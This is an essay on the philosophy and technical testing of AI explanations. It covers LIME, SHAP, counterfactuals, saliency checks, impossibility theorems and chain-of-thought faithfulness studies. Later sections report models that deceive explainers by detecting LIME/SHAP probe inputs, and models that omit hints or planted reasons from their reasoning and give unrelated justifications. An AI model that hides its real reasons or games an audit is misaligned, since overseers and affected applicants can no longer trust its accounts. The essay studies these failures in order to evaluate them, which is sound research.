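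Users also have to know where a simplification stops working. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, and they use a different equation there. Sullivan observes that most people who receive explanations of AI have no comparable knowledge, so an explanation can pass every mathematical test and still mislead them. A company might choose, from many possible explanations, the one its customers will find most agreeable. Suppose a bank's model lowers applicants' scores for both debt and postcode. If the bank always tells applicants how a lower debt would have affected their score, but never how a different postcode would have, it deceives them even though everything it says is true.

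An acceptable simplification leaves out only what would not change the recipient's decision and gives her some idea of when to stop relying on it. It becomes a deception, even if no one intended it, when the missing part would have changed what she did and nothing warns her that it is missing.

### The link between the model and the world

An explanation can describe a model perfectly even when the model is wrong about the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan asks whether scientists who use opaque models give up understanding of the things they study. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting what the model relies on to the phenomenon being studied.

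Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so a neural network that detects skin cancer in photographs might teach them something about the disease even if they cannot follow its calculations. Nobody has comparable evidence connecting facial appearance to dishonesty, and inspecting the weights of a network that supposedly detects dishonesty in faces would not provide any. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) describes Sullivan as holding that such a network offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how things might work, until someone reduces the uncertainty about that connection.

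Transparent models have this problem too. Anyone can see that the bank's scorecard takes off 25 points for a late payment, but finding out whether people who pay late are more likely to default requires repayment records.

Sullivan's argument, however, is mainly about understanding borrowers, while the woman wants to understand why the bank refused her. To answer her, the bank has to say something accurate about its model, however well or badly the model predicts defaults. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* also argues that when mistakes would be more serious, people should demand both stronger validation and more transparency.

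### Accepting outputs because they are reliable

People may not need explanations of a model at all if what matters is evidence that it gets the world right. Sullivan mentions several philosophers who take this position, including Alex John London, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek. London applies the argument to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. London would judge a diagnostic model the same way, by carefully testing its accuracy in a specific use. Medical theories about why a treatment ought to work have often been wrong, so a plausible explanation of how the model works would be a poor substitute for such tests.

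Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, a more general position that they developed for computer simulations. They argue that people are justified in believing the result of a process they cannot follow if that process reliably produces true results. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the software and comparing its results with measurements, from testing whether the results change much when the assumptions change slightly, from the record of similar methods, and from expert judgment.

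This works best where someone eventually finds out the right answer, as when a biopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis. A bank, by contrast, learns whether the people it accepts repay their loans, but not whether the people it refuses would have. Its reliability figures therefore leave out the woman and everyone else it turned down.

An applicant refused by a bank could not learn what happened in her own case from even a complete record of past ones. If 95 out of every 100 refusals are correct, hers may be one of the other five. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need to know the reasons for decisions about them in order to stand up for their own interests, by adapting what they do or contesting mistakes. Fleisher, who draws on Vredenburgh's work, says that people are owed the moral reasons for their treatment. These must be the reasons that actually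 drove the decision, and the person must be able to understand them. A bank that cites low income fails to give the applicant such an explanation if income had nothing to do with the refusal.

A reliabilist could reply that the bank does have a justification, since its model makes fewer mistakes than loan officers would. That is a good reason to use the model, but if the bank has somebody else's debts on the woman's file, the model's overall accuracy will not help her discover the error. London's argument is stronger for a patient who mainly wants the right diagnosis than for an applicant who wants to dispute a refusal.

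### When an explanation takes too long

People may sometimes have to rely on trust even though a good explanation exists. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen between people who are honest and want to understand each other.

One account represents a person's knowledge as a network of concepts, some of which the explainer and listener share. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a shared concept and show how the new one connects to it. For example, a doctor could understand a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, by comparing it to asking several colleagues for a second opinion. An engineer who doesn't think of this comparison may start with mathematics the doctor can't follow.

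Most of the assumptions make explanation easy. Both parties want it to succeed and communicate perfectly, every concept in the explainer's network is linked to every other, and the listener accepts any chain of links, however long. But neither party knows which concepts they share, so the explainer has to try them one at a time. The expected number of tries is

N_R / (N_K + 1).

If the explainer knows 300 concepts and the listener shares 10 of them, this comes to about 27. If the explainer knew 600 and the listener still shared only 10, it would be about 55. Greater expertise can therefore make a person or a machine worse at explaining.

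Each try has a cost, and success brings a single benefit, so it makes sense to continue only while the chance of success on the next try, multiplied by the benefit, is greater than the cost. Each failure suggests that the two have less in common than they hoped. If they begin by considering every amount of overlap equally likely, their estimated chance of success is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. (The paper prints a slightly different formula for the second try, but its own rule for updating beliefs gives 1/3.) If each try costs a tenth of the benefit, they should give up after eight failures. If they share 10 concepts out of 300, this will happen about three times in four. People who start out confident that they share a certain amount will keep going for longer, because a few failures barely change their minds.

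A listener who has run out of time can reject the result or take it on trust. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute, because the listener cannot connect the result to anything else she knows, and so cannot adapt it or explain it to others. They also worry that language models will win people's trust with facile explanations and that people will then ask for fewer real ones. But they see one advantage in trust, since people who accept only what they can connect to their existing knowledge may limit what they can learn.

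The mathematics shows that time can run out, which is weaker than the paper's claim that trust may be permanently necessary. The explainer in the model searches blindly, whereas real explainers have some idea of what other people know, and listeners can say when they are lost. A loan officer would not need 27 attempts to mention debt. The model also has no false explanations, because every link the explainer offers is real, so it cannot show how likely people are to accept a fluent explanation that is wrong. Truong and colleagues recommend that AI systems earn trust through verified track records, as calculators have, but the woman can learn as little about her own case from a track record as from any other evidence of reliability.

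### What a proof checker can do

Mathematicians have recently had to accept a result on different grounds. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A person would have had to read almost 200 lines a second to finish the proof in that time.

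People can accept the theorem without understanding its proof, because the checker applies fixed rules to each step, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. They still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is tiny compared with the proof.

The checker does not give anyone an understanding of the proof. Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (September 2026) accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A mathematician who knows only that the proof passed can rely on the theorem, but has not learned any ideas from the proof that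 she could use elsewhere.

For explanations of AI models, the closest thing to a proof checker may be two tests that Sullivan adapts from the philosophy of science. Let b be the opaque model and e the simpler model that explains it. The "map" test requires both to give the same output for every input x:

b(x) = e(x).

Existing methods do not pass. In a comparison that Sullivan cites, the best one only approached 85% agreement. High agreement can also mislead. If most people in the postcodes that the second bank marks down also have large debts, a rule based on debt will match most of the bank's decisions, even though debt has little influence on those decisions.

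The "elimination" test looks at the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant. If they really are irrelevant, a tester should be able to remove any combination of them, Y, from the full set of features, X, without changing the decision:

b(X − Y) = b(X).

The first bank's letter mentioned only debt, which implied that the late payment was irrelevant. The letter fails because removing the late payment would raise the woman's score to 85 and get her the loan. An explanation that cites both debt and the late payment passes, because removing the 15 points for the age of her accounts leaves her with 45 and the bank still refuses her. The second bank's letter would fail if someone tried a different postcode.

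Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this test. One difficulty is that removing a feature can mean different things. If the tester sets the average age of the woman's accounts to seven years instead of taking away the points for age, her score becomes 80, and the explanation that passed before fails. Another difficulty is that 20 supposedly irrelevant features can be removed in more than a million combinations, and a pass would cover only one person's decision by one version of the model. A proof that Lean has verified stays verified, and outsiders could check it themselves, whereas they usually cannot run a bank's model.

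A counterfactual explanation is much easier to check than the claim that the woman's debt was "the reason", because it specifies exactly which figure to change. No program can check the claim about her debt until somebody defines "the reason" precisely.

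## Technical tests of explanations produced after the decision

Post hoc methods define "the reason" for an output precisely. LIME fits a simple model around one case, SHAP divides the output among the inputs, and a counterfactual method searches for a change to the inputs that would alter the output. Because a program can calculate all of these, researchers can test how much they reveal about a model.

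### LIME: a simple model around one case

Fleisher defends LIME as an idealization. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, since it only has to run the model and needs no access to its inner workings. LIME runs copies of the case through the model, each with some parts left out at random. A person can recognise these parts, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph, even if the model uses something else. LIME then fits a weighted sum to the results, which is limited to a few of these parts so that a person can read it.

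If f is the model, g the weighted sum and π(z) the weight of copy z, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original, LIME chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]².

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training. But LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model had learned a quirk of this dataset that would not help it classify posts from elsewhere.

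Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits. If a model calls sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour is everywhere. A weighted sum may also fit badly when the model's output changes in a complicated way near the case, so they suggest telling the reader how good the fit is. They consider LIME fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

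### SHAP: dividing the output among the inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP treats a model's inputs as the members and divides among them the difference between the model's output for a given case and its output for a reference point.

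To calculate the attributions, start with a reference applicant and replace her details with the real applicant's, one at a time, noting how much each replacement changes the output. The answer may depend on the order, so do this for every possible order and take the average. As a formula, the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest do not. The second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

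Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division has three attractive properties. The attributions add up to the difference being explained. A missing input gets an attribution of zero. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's attribution does not fall.

An exact calculation has to cover every combination of inputs, more than a billion for 30 inputs, so in practice programs estimate the result. Someone also has to decide what value an "absent" input should have. Lundberg and Lee average over other cases in the data, often assuming that inputs are independent of each other. The program may then run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. A simpler version takes the absent values from one fixed reference applicant.

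The choice of reference changes the attributions even for the bank's scorecard. The woman's attributions of −30 for debt, −25 for the late payment and +15 for the age of her accounts come from comparing her with someone who spends 30% of income on debt, has never paid late and has brand-new accounts. If the bank instead compares her with someone who spends 40% on debt, has never paid late and has eight-year-old accounts, the attributions become −10, −25 and −25. Debt is now the least important reason for her refusal, and the age of her accounts counts against her. Both sets of attributions are correct for the same scorecard.

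### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that would help

A person refused a loan may want to know why, to contest the decision, or to get a different one next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that none of these requires knowing the model's internal logic, which may involve millions of interacting variables and which the company may want to keep secret. They say it is enough to tell her, for example, that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

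This sounds like Esposito's position, since both separate explanation from transparency. But a counterfactual has a connection to the model that Esposito's criterion of success leaves out, because the only way to find a true one is to run the model. The method of Wachter and colleagues searches for an altered applicant x′ who minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′),

where x is the real applicant, y′ is the desired output and d measures how different the two applicants are. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

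Choosing the distance measure d takes the most judgment. Wachter and colleagues tried several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With ordinary squared distance and race restricted to the two values in the data, the program proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which no student could have. They got sensible results by dividing each change by the typical spread of that input and adding up the absolute changes, which tends to leave most inputs unchanged.

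The explanation for one black student was that she would have had an average predicted grade if she had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. This counterfactual exposed the network's use of race. The explanations for white students came from the same network but mentioned only the exam. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves out race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

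They also recommend giving several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change. Their method treats the inputs as independent, so it may advise someone to raise her income without accounting for the new job she would need. Within these limits, I think their argument is sound for the applicant who wants to act.

### Two models with the same explanation

Even an exact attribution may reveal little. Suppose an applicant has a high income and low debt, and the reference applicant has neither. Model A gives a score of 1 only to people who have both. Model B adds 0.5 for a high income and 0.5 for low debt.

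| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| High income and low debt | 1 | 1 |
| High income only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low debt only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In model B, each advantage contributes 0.5 whether it is added first or second. In model A, the advantage added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so each contributes 0.5 on average over the two possible orders. SHAP therefore assigns 0.5 to income and 0.5 to debt for both models.

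Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.4. The applicant gets the loan under either model. His sister, who has a high income but a lot of debt, gets it under model B but not under model A. He can't tell from his explanation whether she will get the loan. The program has made no error, and the attributions have all the properties that Lundberg and Lee require, but the attributions don't show how the inputs combine.

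LIME does a little better here. If each changed input halves a copy's weight, LIME gives each advantage about 0.67 for model A and 0.5 for model B. Its weighted sum fits B perfectly but not A, so reporting the fit would at least show the reader that something is missing. Counterfactuals distinguish the models directly. The applicant would have lost the loan under model A if either his income or his debt had been worse, but under model B only if both had been.

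### Sanity checks for saliency maps

For images, a feature attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. These maps often look convincing because they tend to pick out the bird in a picture of a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produces very similar pictures. They proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model.

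The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network on data with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In both tests, a map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal.

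The GradCAM method passed, and so did simple gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its attributions became unrelated to the originals almost immediately, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the map of a randomised network for a real explanation.

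Later work has weakened the verdicts on particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observed that a picture of a single digit contains only one thing to highlight, so even a random network may highlight it. They built tasks with more than one candidate, including one in which each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while an untrained network's highlighted both. Guided Backpropagation now passed, although the evidence is largely example maps.

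Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test, because one noisy map never resembles another. The test also assumes that randomising a layer changes the network's behaviour, which it may not. In one common design, where connections carry signals past each layer, the outputs before and after randomisation remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map should stay similar too. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the images and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomisation test.

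Researchers still use the checks in 2026, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the randomisation test only as a complementary diagnostic because of these shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers both checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. But passing the randomisation test is not necessary when randomisation leaves the network's behaviour largely intact. Nobody in this debate disputes that a map cannot explain a model it does not depend on.

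### Deception and disagreement

A company can also build a model to deceive the explainer. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of an application, many of which look unlike any real one. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model can detect such copies and treat them differently. A lender could therefore discriminate against real applicants while judging the copies on harmless factors, which the explanation would then cite.

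Explanation methods can disagree even when no one is trying to deceive. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022. They found that popular methods often explained the same prediction differently, and that practitioners often used ad hoc rules of thumb to choose between them.

Explanations can disagree even when they all use Shapley values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions that differ in how they fill in absent inputs, but otherwise computed them all in the same way. Some versions largely agreed with each other, but the version that fills in zeros did not match those that draw values from real data. No version scored best on every technical measure.

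Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The woman's two sets of attributions differ because they are based on comparisons with different people. But a bank that is allowed to choose the comparison can also choose whether to blame her debt or her late payment, and an applicant who receives only one set of numbers will not know that the bank had a choice.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

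Suppose a lender gives 10 points to people with exactly two credit cards and none to anyone else. An applicant has three cards, and the reference applicant has one. Both score zero, so there is no difference in score to divide, and the attribution for the number of cards must be zero. Yet the applicant could gain 10 points by giving up a card.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is very general. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

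Imagine someone who has to judge from an attribution whether the output would rise or fall if an applicant's income went up a little. Call the rate at which she correctly recognises one kind of model her sensitivity, and the rate for the other kind her specificity. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. The theorem states that for the least favourable models,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

which is no better than guessing. The proof exploits the fact that these attributions depend on the model's behaviour near the reference as well as near the applicant. One can fix the behaviour near the applicant and then bend the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any value at all. A model whose output rises with income and one whose output falls can thus receive the same number.

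The theorem requires a flexible type of model, such as a neural network of reasonable size. For a linear model, all the common methods give the right answer. Because a worst case may be rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves, they prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they tested whether attributions could identify which direction of change would raise the output, and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

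People do use attributions in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The credit card example shows why that conclusion does not follow.

The proposed remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs. The check never raises a false alarm and catches over 90% of real responses, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. This is laborious for a person but often easy for a computer, though the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may have to change together.

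Work from 2026 has confirmed the limits and added another. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that with three or more inputs, the order in which adding inputs raises the output fastest can change while the Shapley values stay the same. The paper attributes this to the requirement of linearity.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine what happens when a company retrains its model. Income and debt ratio are closely correlated in lending data, so a model can rely on either one and predict about equally well. Which one it favours may depend on the random numbers used in training, so retraining could change the official main reason for a refusal even when the data stay the same. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of inputs in 68% of 77 public datasets. They prove that when such inputs are interchangeable, no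 ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. The core of the proof, which takes four lines, is that if two equally good models rely on the inputs in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change when one model replaces the other. The proof has been verified with the proof checker Lean.

They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and shows interchangeable inputs as tied. The average better reflects what the data support. It is less helpful to an applicant refused by one particular model, because that model may have relied almost entirely on her income. The average would describe her case properly only if the bank also based its decision on all 25 models.

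### Rudin's argument for using transparent models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use transparent models whenever the stakes are high, because explanations of opaque models are imperfect. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who cannot tell which cases those are has reason to distrust both the explanation and the model. Rudin also denies that transparent models have to be less accurate, especially for tables of meaningful data.

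The inventors of the main methods accept part of this criticism. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that an explanation usually has to describe the whole model to be completely faithful. But they argue that it only needs to be faithful near the case in question, and that a method that works on any model lets people compare transparent and opaque ones. Lundberg and Lee add that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often complex. Fleisher's defence of idealizations is also a reply to Rudin, since a simplification can be false in places and still help people understand.

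Rudin's argument applies to explanations that imitate a model, but a counterfactual reports only one of the model's outputs. "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" can be entirely true without being a copy of the model, because it doesn't cover other applicants. Explanations can therefore avoid falsehood more often than Rudin's argument implies. Avoiding falsehood is also less useful than the argument implies, since in the two-model example the attributions were exactly right and the reader still could not predict the next decision.

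Her practical advice still holds after these replies. If a scorecard predicts repayment as well as a neural network does, the bank gains nothing by choosing the network and then explaining it. An applicant can work out every counterfactual from the scorecard herself, and an auditor need not wonder which reference the bank picked. The case for post hoc methods depends on the simpler model actually being less accurate, which someone has to measure for each use.

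### Tests without readers

All the tests so far compare an explanation with a model, and can be run without anyone reading the explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether the technical scores predict how readers judge explanations. Their 37 participants, some professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with one of the eight versions of Shapley attribution or with no explanation, and rated the explanations as clear or confusing.

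The version that fills in zeros had the best average score on a standard faithfulness test, which removes the inputs with the highest attributions and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, although the scores of the eight versions overlapped. Participants found this version the most confusing, with odds of a "clear" rating 43% below average. The version they found clearest, which draws each absent input separately from the data, had odds 52% above average and an unremarkable faithfulness score. Across all the versions, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that better technical scores were not associated with greater clarity or confidence.

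Clarity is only a reader's impression. A program can confirm that both of the applicant's attributions are exactly 0.5, and he may find them clear, but someone has to ask him whether he now believes that a high income alone would get his sister the loan.

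## Tests of what language models say about their own reasoning

Suppose the bank replaces both its neural network and its letter-writing program with one language model. The model reads the woman's application, refuses it and writes the letter. If she writes back to ask why her debt mattered more than her late payment, the model answers that too. The output of LIME and SHAP is harder to read, but each number comes from a defined calculation. No defined calculation connects the model's letter to its decision. Because the same network produced both, the letter may draw on whatever led to the refusal, but it may also be no more closely connected to the refusal than a plausible letter from another program.

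A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and each addition depends on the text so far. If the model writes a chain of thought before it decides, that reasoning can therefore influence the decision. An explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced the decision, and may or may not describe it accurately.

### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

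Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output never really explains how it produced that output. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and produces more text that fits the request. To describe how it reached the first answer, it would need information about its training data, its weights or its internal activity at the time. Sarkar assumes that it has no access to these and concludes that its explanation cannot reflect them, even when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single request. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

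One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were, and that they could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations. They can give a user arguments for and against an answer, which may help her think about it, provided the system displays a warning that they don't describe how it works. Users often don't need to know how the system works. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, mainly needs to know what the formula does, and can check an explanation of that against the formula itself.

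The weak point in the argument is its assumption that a model cannot access the computation behind its answer. While a model writes its explanation, components called attention layers retrieve information from earlier positions in the text, including results the model computed while working out its answer. Some of the relevant information is therefore available, but only experiments can show whether the model uses it.

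### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, did a sum. The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for the network, in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others, then suppressed or swapped features in the real model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the trace.

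For 36 + 59, the trace showed two parallel paths that together produced the answer, 95. One path estimated the size of the sum. It led from features for adding something near 57, through a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path determined the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

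When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached its answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer, but the two paths did not work that way. The researchers also traced the sum within this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through weight adjustments that no text describes. Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator had the same problem, but here one network both does the sum and explains it.

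There is also evidence for the two paths outside the trace. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To get the year, 1995, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

A pupil can use Claude's explanation to check the sum as well as they could use a teacher's. But the explanation wouldn't help an engineer find where the model's arithmetic might fail, because it doesn't describe the steps the model used.

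Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successes to publish. Anthropic says that even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours to work through. So the case shows that a model can give a false account of how it reached a correct answer, but not how often this happens.

### Reasoning that comes first

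Lindsey and colleagues also traced some chains of thought. In a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was taking the square root of 64. The trace showed that it did so, and it got 8 whatever answer the user suggested. A harder problem required 5 times the cosine of 23,423, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote down 0.8 for the cosine as though it had calculated it, but the trace showed that it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude changed its working to reach the new one.

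Reasoning can therefore mislead even when it comes before the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets out three requirements for a faithful chain of thought, using P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer.

- C is sufficient if someone who reads only C can tell what A will be. In the notation of information theory, the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
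- C is complete if P gives no further information about A to someone who already has C, so that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- C is necessary if changing it would change A.

Suppose the bank's language model writes three paragraphs about debt and then refuses the woman because of her postcode. The paragraphs are sufficient, since a reader could predict the refusal from them. They are incomplete, because they leave out her postcode, which affected the answer. If the model would have refused her whatever it wrote, they are also unnecessary. Claude's working on the cosine was incomplete too, because it left out the user's 4.

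### Hint tests

A researcher can test whether a chain of thought is complete by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the chain of thought should mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that biases in a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they found that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

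Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

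Models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. The type of hint mattered more. Models mentioned the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and the earlier conversation only 35.5%.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost double the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted looser acknowledgments, and that the model itself may have changed. When Young replaced the judge with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate for the same answers rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

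A hint test also checks for only one influence. A chain of thought that mentions the professor may leave out everything else that affected the answer, and a model that discloses planted hints could still fail to disclose that a postcode affected its answer.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords related to the hints. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress what they have recognised. But a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out nearly all of the reasoning, so its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence of concealment. The gap still matters in practice, because a bank's customer would normally see only the final text.

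The newest models in Young's test date from early 2026. Two DeepSeek models differed by 15 percentage points under identical conditions, so none of these rates is a safe estimate for a later model, even one from the same company.

### Planting a reason in the model's own reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the hint in the chain of thought instead of the question. They wrote 50 requests for which one item almost always appears in the answer, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave this item out, worded as if the model had written it, and let the model continue from there.

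Some planted reasons were extreme, such as avoiding Einstein because he was human and the writer hated humans. Others were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The experiment repeated each request 100 times on three open-weight models, producing 45,000 answers, including those from a comparison condition with nothing planted. Hao and colleagues then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it stated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

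| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item appears, nothing planted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item appears, extreme reason planted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item appears, plausible reason planted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason disclosed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason disclosed | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The planted sentences usually changed the answer, and the models rarely disclosed the extreme ones. A typical reply was that the list was meant to cover a variety of scientific fields, an explanation unrelated to the planted reason.

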